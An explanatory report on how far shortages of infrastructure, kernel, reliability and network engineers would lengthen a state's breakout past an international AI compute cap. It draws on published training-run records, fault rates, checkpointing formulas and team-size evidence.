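# Infrastructure and accelerator-software engineers as a limit on national AI breakout

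## What a breakout is and what would make engineers its bottleneck

In AI policy, a breakout is a state's move to train AI beyond what an international agreement allows, openly or in secret. Such agreements exist only as proposals so far, but anyone weighing one has to ask how long a government would need if it decided to cheat, which analysts call the breakout time. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) define it as the "time it would take a country to develop dangerous AI capabilities", or to do certain AI activities, likely in violation of agreements or monitoring. It is measured from the decision to break out until the state has the forbidden capability.

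The idea of a breakout comes from nuclear arms control. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react. *AI Breakout Time*, an essay from September 2026, proposes the same approach for a pause in AI, with limits on models and chips set so that anyone who cheated would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The estimate could easily be wrong, so the wide margin is meant to keep the true figure at one year or more. An agreement that leaves cheaters a stronger model to start from has to allow fewer chips to keep the same breakout time.

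The usual tool in these proposals is a compute cap, an agreed limit on the computing power used to train AI models. That computing power is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty with such a cap. The draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for any run between 10²² and 10²⁴. This limit is low enough that a state would be breaking out if it trained another model with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

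### Why analysts count chips and power

Estimates of breakout time mostly start from hardware, with good reason. AI developers train their models on accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculation, such as Nvidia's GPUs (graphics processing units). In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call these chips the "fundamental substrate" of AI development. They prefer tracking them to searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make the chips. Power matters too, though perhaps less. In *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, looks at how fast a unified American project could grow and expects chips to run short before electricity does.

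Hardware also leaves traces that make it much easier to count than engineers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, with about 1.12 million attributed to China. The paper adds that satellites can reliably find a facility that draws more than 10 megawatts, roughly the draw of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

So the timing comes from the hardware as well. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, asks how much notice a country should give before it leaves an agreement, and settles on four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, goes further and writes down an equation for progress:

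rate of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here F is how capable the current AI is, and φ(F) is the boost that AI gives to research. K is all the compute a country has, x is the share that goes to research, and ε is a number Gan sets at one half, so four times the compute doubles the speed. A follower also learns from the leader, but learns less as it catches up. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during a pause, and by month 24 a secret push would take only 5.74 months.

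Gan presents these numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of what either country could do. The equation includes chips, data centres and electricity but has no term for staff. *AI Breakout Time* similarly takes staff for granted, since it asks how long "a skilled team with capacious resources" would need.

Leaving engineers out makes no difference if skilled ones are available wherever there are chips. If they aren't, a breakout would take longer than an estimate based on hardware alone, and a few extra months would be a large addition to a window of 5.74 months.

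### What happens in a training run

A training run is the long calculation that produces a model. Developers show the model an enormous amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, a little at a time to improve its predictions. A single chip would take too long, so thousands share the work. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on finding faults in such runs, mentions one on 12,288 GPUs and another, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, on 32,000.

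In each step of the run, every accelerator works through its own portion of the text and calculates how the weights should change. Before the next step begins, the accelerators exchange these results over the network and add them up, so that every copy of the model makes the same change. Engineers call this exchange collective communication. In Meta's work with about 100,000 GPUs, an ordinary step took around 20 seconds (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*).

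No chip can start the next step until all of them have finished the current one, so one slow chip slows all the others and one broken chip stops them. The whole cluster then has to restart from the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the run). Salpekar and colleagues put the failure rate at one every 18 minutes for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Infrastructure engineers keep the machines going by looking after the hardware, the network, the storage and the recovery from faults. *SCOUT* points out that when a run stops, somebody (or some program) has to work out which part failed, because a wrong guess can restart the job on the same faulty machine. How well this work goes determines the effective training time, the share of clock time in which the run makes progress.

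Training doesn't have to run in lockstep. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system that splits a cluster into groups, each with its own training loop, so that a failure in one group leaves the others running. Salpekar and colleagues built a similar system. These designs waste fewer chip-hours, but engineers have to write and maintain the software, so a state that is short of engineers would still have to assign some of them to this work.

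### Kernels, CUDA, CANN and MFU

Each accelerator's work consists of operations such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. A compute kernel (unrelated to the Linux kernel) is a small program that runs one such operation on one kind of chip. Kernel engineers write and tune these programs. Their work matters because an accelerator reaches its advertised speed only when every operation in the model has an efficient kernel that suits the hardware, according to *CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), which presents a Huawei tool for writing kernels with AI. New model designs bring new operations, and *CANN Bench* (2026) argues that the list of operations for Huawei's chips now grows faster than people can write kernels by hand.

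CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, including its libraries of ready-made kernels. CANN is Huawei's counterpart for its Ascend accelerators. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives Huawei's account of CANN's structure. A driver controls the chip, and a runtime above it launches programs and manages memory. Above the runtime are the libraries, which contain the kernels and HCCL, a package for collective communication that is the counterpart of Nvidia's NCCL. An adapter connects CANN to PyTorch, a framework in which many researchers write their models. A researcher's code can therefore look much the same on either chip, though nearly all the software beneath it is different.

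The evidence on how much that difference matters is mixed. Huawei's paper calls porting, which means moving software from one kind of chip to another so that it runs correctly and fast, "almost friction-free", though Huawei has an obvious interest in saying so. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of Ascend chips, found that the popular serving software it examined only partly matched the CUDA version's features, and that the match varied from one release to the next. Both papers are about serving finished models to users, not training new ones, so neither can settle how much the difference would matter in a breakout.

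The standard way to measure how well all this software works is model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) gives the formula: the calculations per second that go into the model itself, divided by the theoretical peak of all the chips. For example, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a run on H100s that averaged 558 trillion operations per second on each chip, against a peak of 989 trillion:

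MFU = 558 ÷ 989 = 0.56, or 56%

No training run reaches 100%. The same paper cites 794.5 trillion as the most an H100 can reach in practice on the main operation, and the run achieved 70% of that.

At 558 trillion operations per second each, 1,000 H100s would take about three weeks to reach the draft treaty's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. If worse software halved the MFU to 28%, they would take about six weeks.

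A newer chip doesn't guarantee a faster run. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% on Nvidia's B300, which has a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second. That comes to about 470 trillion per chip, less than the older H100s delivered. Counting the slow warm-up after restarts, the MFU was 18%. The two projects trained different models, and *Deep Ignorance* used just 128 chips, so the comparison doesn't show whose engineers were better. But an analyst who multiplies a country's chips by their advertised speed could be wrong by a factor of two to five from that step alone.

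### When engineers are the binding constraint

Strictly, a bottleneck is a binding constraint, the factor whose increase would shorten the breakout, though people often use the word for anything scarce or expensive. Engineers are the bottleneck only if having more of them would get the state to the forbidden capability sooner.

If a government needs eight months to install its chips, and its engineers can prepare the software in five of those months (by working on a smaller cluster, for example), doubling the number of engineers would not shorten the breakout. There might still be a real shortage of engineers, with companies poaching each other's staff and salaries rising sharply, but it would end before the chips were ready.

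Now suppose that the software needs eleven months. The chips sit idle for three of them, and in this case extra engineers would be worth having if they sped up the work. Some work doesn't divide well. If a fault shows up only once every few days on a full-size cluster, ten people won't see it ten times as often as one, so hiring doesn't remove the constraint, which is time on the cluster.

A shortage of engineers can also slow a run instead of delaying its start. Halving the MFU slows a run as much as losing half of the chips. A state with plenty of spare chips could compensate by using more of them, though only up to a point, because bigger clusters break down more often. A state with few chips doesn't have that option, so the same shortage of engineers should hurt China more than the United States if the chip counts above are roughly right.

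An analyst who overlooks a real shortage of engineers will think a breakout is faster than it is and push for tighter rules than necessary. Believing in a shortage that doesn't exist seems clearly worse, because the analyst will tell a government that it has months to respond when it doesn't. It therefore makes sense to demand more evidence for the claim that engineers would hold up a breakout than for the claim that they wouldn't.

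### The United States and China

The United States and China would start from very different positions. The United States would restart or extend existing clusters. Finke puts US models about seven months ahead of China's, and many US engineers already work on Nvidia chips with CUDA. The country could also pool its companies' resources. Epoch AI estimated that a national project could bring a training run of around 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP forward from the end of the decade to the end of 2027, for a smaller share of GDP than NASA received during the Apollo programme.

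Even under a cap, many of the people who run data centres would probably keep their jobs, because the draft by Scher and colleagues lets countries keep using today's AI in monitored facilities. They would, however, get out of practice with very large training runs. The engineering would get harder if the government joined its clusters into one larger than anyone had run before. Salpekar and colleagues found that methods that worked well on 32,000 GPUs lost more than half of the training time on 100,000.

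China would train on Ascend chips, or on a mix of Ascend and Nvidia. The US government limits the supply of advanced American chips to China. *2028* (2026), by the American AI developer Anthropic, discusses this policy and calls compute the most important ingredient in developing AI. Beijing could hardly count on buying more Nvidia chips during a breakout. Every model it moved to Ascend would need fast kernels under CANN, and a mixed fleet would need two sets of kernels and two communication libraries. China could run separate jobs on each kind of chip, but then no run could use the whole fleet.

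To estimate the delay, an analyst lists the jobs in a frontier training run, measures the work in each, counts the people in each country who could do it, and allows for the part that AI now does. The analyst then converts any remaining shortage into months by comparing when the staff would be ready with when the chips would be.

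## Listing the jobs in a frontier training run and the people they take

A frontier training run (one near the largest scale so far) needs researchers, who usually come to mind as "AI talent", and people in at least five other jobs. An analyst has to distinguish these jobs because a country may have plenty of people for one and very few for another.

Researchers choose the model's architecture, its training data and the recipe, which includes settings such as the learning rate (how far each step changes the weights). Framework engineers write the software that divides the model among thousands of chips. Kernel engineers work with compiler engineers, who maintain the programs that translate code into instructions for the chip. Reliability engineers find faults and restart the run, and network engineers maintain the links that carry data between chips. Data-centre operations staff install the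 machines, replace broken parts and keep the power and cooling on.

| Job | Before the run | During the run | After the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Test the architecture, data and settings in small runs | Watch the learning curves and decide when to step in | Evaluate the model, plan the next one |
| Framework engineers | Split the model across chips, test at growing scale | Fix bugs that appear only with many chips | Clean up the emergency fixes |
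| Kernel and compiler engineers | Write and tune kernels for the chip and the model | Track down slow or wrong calculations | Prepare for the next chip |
| Reliability engineers | Test machines, set up monitoring, checkpoints and restarts | Remove faulty machines, restart the run | Trace the faults that kept coming back |
| Network engineers | Lay out and test the links | Find slow or broken links, reroute traffic | Retune for a larger cluster |
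| Operations staff | Install and power the machines | Swap parts | Repair and upgrade |

Companies divide these jobs differently. In *Scaling AI Infrastructure at OpenAI*, a talk hosted by the monitoring company Datadog, the speaker described a single infrastructure team that helps debug and manage almost everything beneath the researchers' code.

### Who can stand in for whom

A run can go wrong even when all the hardware works, and fixing it then takes researchers. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta AI trained OPT-175B, a model about the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, sometimes shot up mid-run. The team found that it could recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. An engineer with no background in machine learning would probably not have known to try that. But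 the team took most of its settings from the published description of GPT-3, so a good existing recipe reduces the research a run needs.

Researchers can cover a fair amount of the framework work, since many of them already use the open frameworks, but mistakes can waste training runs. A bug in the code that splits large calculations among chips ruined some early OPT-175B runs, according to the course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training*. Speed can also drop as a job grows. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a South Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs on which Upstage trained its Solar Open model. Throughput fell by 22% when the job went from 16 machines to 60, and engineers had to change how the framework divided the work to recover the lost speed.

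Whether kernels need a specialist depends on how new the chip is. Researchers can write some kernels themselves in Triton, a language that hides much of the chip's detail. OpenAI mostly used Triton kernels for its GPT-4.5 model, and PyTorch's standard operations where speed mattered little, according to a systems engineer in *GPT-4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from OpenAI staff. But on the Korean cluster the B200 was new and Triton didn't yet support the matching version of CUDA, so some code failed to compile. A researcher can look for a way around such a problem or wait, while a compiler engineer can fix it. Specialist work can also speed up training. Skipping unnecessary padding in one matrix operation made Solar Open's training 14.5% faster.

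Network engineers are probably the hardest to replace with researchers. Lablup's software restarted failed jobs automatically, but 8 of the 12 sequences of restarts failed, mostly because of software or network faults that a restart couldn't fix. One job failed 30 times in a row. When restarts fail, someone has to work out whether the fault is in a cable, a switch, a driver or the communication library, and machine-learning research teaches very little of that.

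Operations work is easy to overlook because other companies often do it. Meta trained OPT-175B in Microsoft's cloud, where Microsoft looked after the hardware and Meta's team could replace a broken machine from a web page. A government that built its own site would have to find its own hardware staff. Small mistakes can matter. On the Korean cluster, nobody renewed the GPU licences after a hardware replacement, and automatic restarts failed for hours because the job needed 60 machines and too few could join. Ordinary data centres employ people with most of these skills, so this is likely the easiest job to fill from outside AI.

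Reliability engineers can also come from outside AI. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), a short course for people who know supercomputing but may be new to training language models, covers failures, checkpoints and automatic restarts on the laboratory's own machines. The course suggests that a government with supercomputing centres has staff who already have some of the skills needed, although taking it would not make them experts on 100,000 chips.

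### OPT-175B as a run kept alive by a few people

The best record of researchers doing the engineers' jobs is the 114-page logbook of the OPT-175B run, which Meta released with the model. The run began in November 2021 and ended in January 2022. According to the course notes, the team had 1,024 GPUs for three months and was under orders not to let them sit idle, because idle time cost $2,500 an hour.

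Staff spent much of the day watching training curves. They paused the run when the loss looked unstable, lowered the learning rate, swapped out machines and restarted. Zhang and colleagues count at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures, or more than one every two days, and estimate another 70 or more automatic ones. In a manual restart, staff paused training, ran diagnostic tests to find the bad machines, took them out of service and resumed from the last checkpoint.

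The paper lists its contributors by job. Of the 19 authors, ten trained and monitored the large model. The five who built the training infrastructure were all among those ten. One more person worked on the data, which makes eleven for pre-training (the main phase of training, on general text). Zhang and colleagues also thank nine people for removing infrastructure obstacles and five for discussions about performance.

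So a group of about ten, with help nearby, can keep a run of 1,000 GPUs going, though with a lot of downtime. *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run, estimates its uptime at only 52% to 59%. The estimate assumes the chips always worked at their best reported speed, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

Meta's later run for Llama 3 used about 16 times as many chips, and they were H100s instead of the older A100s. Meta reported more than 90% effective training time, as Data Center Dynamics notes in *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions*. Failures were more frequent than on OPT-175B, but software recovered from 99% of them without help, according to talk slides on sam.onl (2026). Engineers did much of the recovery work beforehand, when they wrote and tested that software. A state without such software has to write it or lose time as the OPT team did.

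### Team sizes on other runs

Good numbers are scarce. Zhang and colleagues write that earlier papers generally leave out the human effort of keeping an unstable run going, and later reports are not much better.

The available evidence suggests that the head count grows far more slowly than the number of chips. A small team in several locations designed, built and operated Meta's research cluster, which had 16,000 GPUs by 2023, according to Saladi and Bray (2023) in *Building a 5-Exaflop Supercomputer for Meta-AI Research and Supporting Large-Scale Model Training*. Their summary doesn't give the size of the team. Saladi and Bray are both among the nine people whom the OPT paper thanks, so the same few experts seem to have helped with one large project after another.

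The American company Imbue trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch in a few months, also with what it calls a small team of researchers and engineers. But it thanks five people by name at Voltage Park, the company that supplied the cluster, and says it couldn't have done the work without them.

The Korean cluster is a more recent and more detailed example. Five organisations shared the jobs. SK Telecom ran the cloud, Upstage developed the model, Lablup supplied the software that managed the machines, Nvidia supported the hardware and VAST Data supported the storage. Lablup alone credits 14 people, including an intern, though some of them also worked on its general product. If each of the other four organisations assigned just five people, the total would be 34 people for a cluster of 504 GPUs.

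Author lists can undercount the people needed because they leave out the supplier's technicians, or overcount them because they include people who spent only a few days on the project. All of these clusters are also far smaller than a frontier cluster today, so the counts are closer to a minimum for a breakout than an estimate.

### Staffing a run day and night

Another way to get at the number is to ask how many people it takes to watch a run around the clock. A week has 168 hours. If one specialist must always be at a desk and each works 40 hours a week, the desk needs

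168 ÷ 40 = 4.2 people

With six weeks a year of holiday and sick leave, each person averages about 35 hours a week, so the desk needs about 4.75 people, rounded to 5. If the run needs four such desks, for reliability, networking, the software that runs on the chips, and hardware operations, that comes to about 20 people.

A training run probably needs night cover. On the Korean cluster, when people had to restart the job by hand, the median downtime was 3.3 hours but the longest was 53 hours, and Lablup attributes the long delays to failures at night and on weekends. Leaving the OPT-175B machines idle for an eight-hour night would have cost Meta $20,000, probably more than a night shift.

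The figure of 20 depends heavily on its assumptions. In a national emergency, 12 people might be enough if they worked 60 hours a week with no leave. Two desks with broadly trained staff would need 10 people in normal conditions. OPT-175B's ten people are in that range, although they worked on call rather than in fixed shifts. A second site with its own desks would double the number. Keeping a researcher on duty at all hours to watch the loss would add five people.

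The staffing estimate depends most on the share of failures that software is assumed to handle. Salpekar and colleagues give a rate of one failure every 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs, or 560 a week. If each failure took a person an hour, the failures would fill the working weeks of 14 people. If software recovered 99% of them automatically, as in the Llama 3 run, the rest would take less than six hours. A cluster without good recovery software could therefore need several times the staff of one that has it, even with identical hardware.

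These 20 people only keep the run going. The total excludes the people who wrote the kernels, the framework and the recovery software, who make up most of the staff a new kind of run needs.

### Repeating a run and scaling up

In a 2025 discussion of GPT-4.5's pre-training, OpenAI staff said a handful of people could by then retrain GPT-4, the company's leading model two years earlier. GPT-4.5 took "hundreds of people almost all of OpenAI's effort", according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of software-generated notes on the recording. The exact words may be off, but the difference between a handful and hundreds is too large to be a transcription error. The hundreds presumably include researchers and data staff as well as engineers.

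OpenAI trained both GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, and the main difference is that it had already done the GPT-4 run. GPT-4.5 was meant to be a tenfold jump, and Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, says in *GPT-4.5* that the GPT-4 software could not have trained it unchanged. No single cluster had enough chips, so the engineers had to train the model across several clusters. According to Deciphr AI's notes, the team started about a year before the run, and machine-learning and systems staff designed the model together for the last six to nine months of that year. They also did several very large trial runs to find problems early.

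Even so, OpenAI launched the run with unsolved problems. New hardware fails more often in its first months, before staff have learnt how it behaves. At first the status tracker showed about two years to completion, and engineers sped up the run with fixes while training continued. One bug crashed the run only once in every hundred or thousand steps. The team voted on likely causes, and the true cause, a simple summing function in PyTorch, got the fewest votes. When an engineer fixed it, several faults that had looked unrelated also went away. Tootoonchian describes the whole operation as "at the edge of what we could keep up with".

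Small tests would not have caught much of this. Lablup's storage problem, for example, didn't appear on 2 to 4 machines, but on 60 machines the job took more than eight hours to start instead of a few minutes. Each machine's traffic looked normal on its own, but together they flooded the storage system with small, scattered requests. Staff from several of the companies had to compare their measurements to find the cause, and their fixes cut the startup time to under eight minutes.

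A team that repeats the run benefits from all this work. The slow paths and rare crashes in the code have been fixed, the settings are known to work, and the staff can tell worrying training curves from harmless ones. In OpenAI's GPT-4.5 run, about half of the alarming-looking moments turned out to be fine. A handful of people can then launch the job and watch it. They still need a working cluster with its operations staff and suppliers, so the total workforce is larger. They also need the code and some of the people who know it, which is why an outside team with only a published paper can't repeat a run with as few people as OpenAI can.

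A breakout could be either kind of run, depending on what the state wants to train and which chips it uses. Some forbidden runs would repeat earlier ones. Llama 3 trained on up to 16,384 H100s for 54 days, which at an MFU of 40% comes to roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 30 times the cap in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. An American company that had kept its code, a suitable cluster and a few experienced staff could repeat that run without many engineers. If such a model were dangerous enough, a shortage of engineers would hardly slow the United States.

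A government seems more likely to risk a breakout for a better model than those that existed when the agreement began. If that meant a larger run than anyone had done, GPT-4.5 is the closer guide. It took hundreds of people and perhaps a year of preparation, some of it while builders were still installing the chips. AI now does more of this work than it did for GPT-4.5, so both numbers may be too high for a breakout today.

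A long pause would also make frontier training runs harder to repeat, because the draft treaty's cap is only about twice the 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP used to train OPT-175B. On modern chips, a run of that size needs a few hundred GPUs for several weeks, and engineers would learn very little from it about faults that appear on 100,000 GPUs.

If China has to train on Ascend chips, its researchers could reuse the architecture, data and settings of a model that a Chinese company had already trained on Nvidia chips. But its kernel, framework and network engineers would be doing their part for the first time, unless they had already trained at that scale on the same Ascend chips.

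## Keeping a cluster running: the work of reliability and network engineers

A training run stops when any one of its parts stops, so bigger clusters stop more often. Network links alone are enough to show this. Suppose the link between a GPU and its switch lasts five years on average, or about 43,800 hours. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 100,000 such links, so one of them fails every

43,800 ÷ 100,000 = 0.44 hours, or 26 minutes

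Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, cite an estimate that the first failure occurs in less than half an hour. Memory, processors, disks and software fail too. The mean time between failures is the average interval between faults that interrupt a run. If machines fail independently, doubling the cluster halves that interval.

The damage also depends on how long the cluster stands still each time:

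effective training time = 1 − (stall per failure ÷ time between failures)

A run that fails every three hours and stalls for six minutes each time has an effective training time of 97%. If engineers double the cluster and change nothing else, failures come every 90 minutes and effective training time drops to 93%. In practice the drop is larger, because a bigger cluster also takes longer to restart.

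### From fault to restart

Testing machines before use catches many faults with little effort. On a new Microsoft cluster, many jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before training had begun, according to *SIGMA* (2025), a Microsoft Research paper on training with new kinds of chip. The engineers suspected that some machines were faulty from the start, so they built a test that every machine must pass before it runs any jobs.

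A machine that crashes with an error message is easy to deal with. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, detects such faults in about a minute and finds the machine in 2 to 15 minutes, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025). A hang is much harder, because every chip is waiting for the others and no machine reports an error. NCCL, Nvidia's communication library, can wait 30 or 60 minutes before timing out. *Mycroft* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case at ByteDance in which a defective GPU froze a whole job and left no evidence of where it was. Engineers needed more than six hours of test runs to reproduce the fault.

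Their tool, also called Mycroft, records each GPU's progress in sending its data. When an exchange stalls, it follows the chain of waiting GPUs back to the one that stopped first. In production, it detected problems within 15 seconds in 90% of cases and found the GPU responsible within 20 seconds in 60%. Salpekar and colleagues built a similar tool at Meta. When they deliberately caused about 1,500 faults to test it, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

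When its software can narrow a fault to a group of machines, ByteDance removes the whole group, brings in spares and restarts training, and engineers find the cause later. In one hang it removed six machines, and several days of background tests then showed that two of them had defective cores. This shortens the stall but takes good machines out of use, so it suits a company with plenty of chips better than a state that is short of them.

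Most faults don't need complex diagnosis. In 19 ByteDance jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, removing a machine that the monitoring had flagged fixed 33% of failures, retrying fixed 23%, and undoing a recent code change fixed 9%. ByteDance also keeps spare machines ready with their software already loaded, and uses past failure rates to work out how many it needs to cover 99% of cases. With this system, 97% of a three-month run on 9,600 Nvidia GPUs was effective training time.

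Engineers cause some interruptions themselves. In three months of ByteDance's records, 17% of incidents happened because engineers stopped a job to change the code or data. ByteDance saves less urgent changes for the next fault, when the job has to restart anyway.

Engineers repair a failed machine after the run has resumed, so repair time matters mainly for the supply of spares. Microsoft cut the time to detect a bad machine and return a tested one to service from about 56 hours to 5, assuming a replacement was available at once. A country under export controls can't assume that replacements for foreign chips will be available at once.

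### How often to save a checkpoint

A restart also throws away everything since the last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces that loss, but each save takes time. Let C be the time to save a checkpoint, M the mean time between failures and τ the interval between saves. Saving costs a share C/τ of the clock. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves and wastes τ/2 of work, which happens once every M, so it costs a share τ/(2M). The total, C/τ + τ/(2M), is smallest when

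τ = √(2CM)

Lablup measured both inputs on the Korean cluster of 504 GPUs. A save took about 18 seconds, and the run failed every 56.2 hours on average, or 202,320 seconds:

τ = √(2 × 18 × 202,320) ≈ 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes

The team saved every 133.5 minutes. Saves and lost work took up 2.2% of the time, against 1.3% at the best interval, so the mistake made little difference. On a cluster that fails every 18 minutes, the best interval for the same 18-second save would be about 3.3 minutes, and saves and lost work would take up about 18% of the time. Large clusters therefore need saves that hardly interrupt training. ByteDance's system copies the data to the memory of other machines while the chips are calculating, and it can save after every step using less than 0.9% of the time. Building that kind of software is much more work than looking up the formula for the best interval, which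 takes minutes.

### Meta's run on 100,000 GPUs

The most detailed public account of failures at the largest scale is by Salpekar and colleagues. It starts from a job that Meta ran repeatedly on about 32,000 GPUs, with an effective training time of 95% to 97%. The job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or about nine a day at eight GPUs to a server, and each took away five to eight minutes of training time. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions, most often through faults in the GPUs' memory. Faults in the GPUs' processors had once been the most common cause, but they fell to fourth after Meta's engineers learnt to recognise them and isolate the machines.

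With 100,000 GPUs and a failure every 18 minutes, each stall lasted up to 10 minutes, even after a lot of work on faster restarts:

1 − (10 ÷ 18) = 0.44, or 44%

Tripling its chips would have let Meta do only about 40% more training. Finding replacement machines took up to five minutes if no spares were available. Reconnecting the chips took more than three minutes, and the first step after a restart took several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds. The breakdown doesn't include repeating the steps since the last checkpoint, so 44% is probably slightly too high.

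The new design splits the cluster into 12 groups of 8,192 GPUs, each with a full copy of the model. When a machine fails, only its group restarts, and the other 11 carry on. The returning group copies the current state from a healthy one and contributes zeros to the next exchange of results. It then receives the same sum as everyone else and makes the same update, so all the copies match again. Repairing a group still takes ten minutes, but the whole cluster stops for only three of them and runs at eleven-twelfths of its speed for the other seven:

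(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 0.80, or 80%

(The paper prints 11/18 in place of 11/12, which would give 68%, so this looks like a misprint.)

The 80% rests on a single test, in which the engineers killed one group and let it rejoin. The cluster stalled for three minutes after the kill and for another 100 seconds when the group came back, a total of about 4.7 minutes. Two later fixes should halve the first stall, bringing the total close to three minutes, but Meta had not yet repeated the test. With the stalls as measured, effective training time would be about 72%.

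A failure every 18 minutes is also hard to reconcile with Meta's own figures for 32,000 GPUs. At 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, which has 12,500 servers, would have about 29 interruptions a day, or one every 50 minutes. A failure every 18 minutes means 80 a day, nearly three times as many. Salpekar and colleagues call the 18-minute figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, without explaining the difference. Lablup quotes a different estimate, roughly one failure every 30 minutes at this scale.

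The failure rate could plausibly be higher because a newly joined cluster has not had its worst machines removed, as happens with a recurring job, and because the larger cluster also depends on links between buildings. But these reasons are guesses, and the choice of rate matters. With a failure every 50 minutes, the old way of restarting would already give 80% and the new design about 93%, and staff or software would have to handle about 200 failures a week instead of 560. For a breakout on a newly built cluster, the 18-minute figure seems safer to plan with, while 50 minutes may be closer for a cluster that has been running for a year.

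### Wrong answers without an error message

Sometimes a chip gives a wrong answer without reporting an error, which is called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens. A chip may have a manufacturing defect that tests missed, or it may wear out in use, and the fault may appear only at certain voltages or under certain loads. The chip then shares the wrong number with all the others, which spreads the error and hides its source.

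At Meta, 37 of the interruptions on 32,000 GPUs were numerical faults of this general kind. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, and each search took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights in a model with two trillion of them jumped by more than ten million, and the engineers worked out which server held those weights and tested it. That seven servers caused 37 interruptions also suggests that slow diagnosis leads to more interruptions, because a bad server can stop the run again until someone finds it. Meta's staff later wrote a tool that runs the same training steps several times on a server and compares the results, to detect machines that make occasional errors.

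Such faults are rare compared with ordinary breakdowns. Tyagi and colleagues cite six interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training and Google's estimate of one event every week or two during Gemini training. But these faults can still take up a lot of expert time. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of stress tests to locate one.

ByteDance has since automated the search. Suppose one of 24 machines is bad. The software divides them into six groups of four, replays a small version of the job on each group and notes which group fails. It then regroups the machines so that no two from the same group stay together, and replays the job again. The bad machine is the only one that was in both failing groups. In the 19 large jobs, 1.2% of failures reached this step, but engineers still had to design it and keep it working.

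Researchers are also trying to make training tolerate the errors. Tyagi and colleagues simulated hardware defects in 7,664 training runs and found that infrequent errors do little harm to models, but that faults in some circuits, or with some number formats, can ruin a run even at moderate rates. An automatic defence described in *TrainSDC* (2026) brought the results of runs with injected faults close to those of clean runs. If such methods hold up on real clusters, diagnosis would be less urgent because a run could continue while staff look for the bad machine.

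### Building a network for 100,000 chips

Meta's test cluster of 100,000 GPUs was spread over four buildings. Messages between GPUs in different racks in the same zone of a building take 7 times as long as messages within a rack, while those between zones take 15 times as long and those between buildings take 30 times as long. The links between zones and between buildings also can't carry all the traffic that the GPUs could send at once.

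Network engineers deal with this partly by putting chips that exchange data constantly in the same building. In Meta's design, each group of 8,192 GPUs stays in one building, and only the sum at the end of a step travels between buildings. The communication library also has to put enough data on a long link to keep it full, but not so much that it clogs the switches. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta rewrote much of NCCL to do this. The new library, NCCLX, made training steps up to 12% faster.

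Connecting the chips becomes a problem at this size. Salpekar and colleagues found that NCCL took 17 seconds to set up its connections on 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds on 98,000, or about twelve times as long for six times as many chips. Some of the set-up work grows with the square of the number of chips. In standard NCCL, every GPU also has to report to the same central server, and at 100,000 GPUs the last one waits 100 seconds. Beyond 64,000, the queue of connections overflows and the system drops some of them without an error message. An engineer who had only worked with 10,000 GPUs would have had no reason to expect these failures.

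Standard NCCL needed more than four minutes to start on 96,000 GPUs. Si and colleagues at Meta sped up the main part of that process by as much as 11 times, and setting up all the connections took 200 seconds with Meta's improvements. ByteDance had solved an earlier version of the problem. *MegaScale* (2024) describes how its engineers cut start-up from 1,047 seconds to under 5 on 2,048 GPUs, and to under 30 on more than 10,000. Meta still had to do its own rewrite a year later. Each large increase in cluster size seems to need some new network software, even at companies that solved the problem at the previous size.

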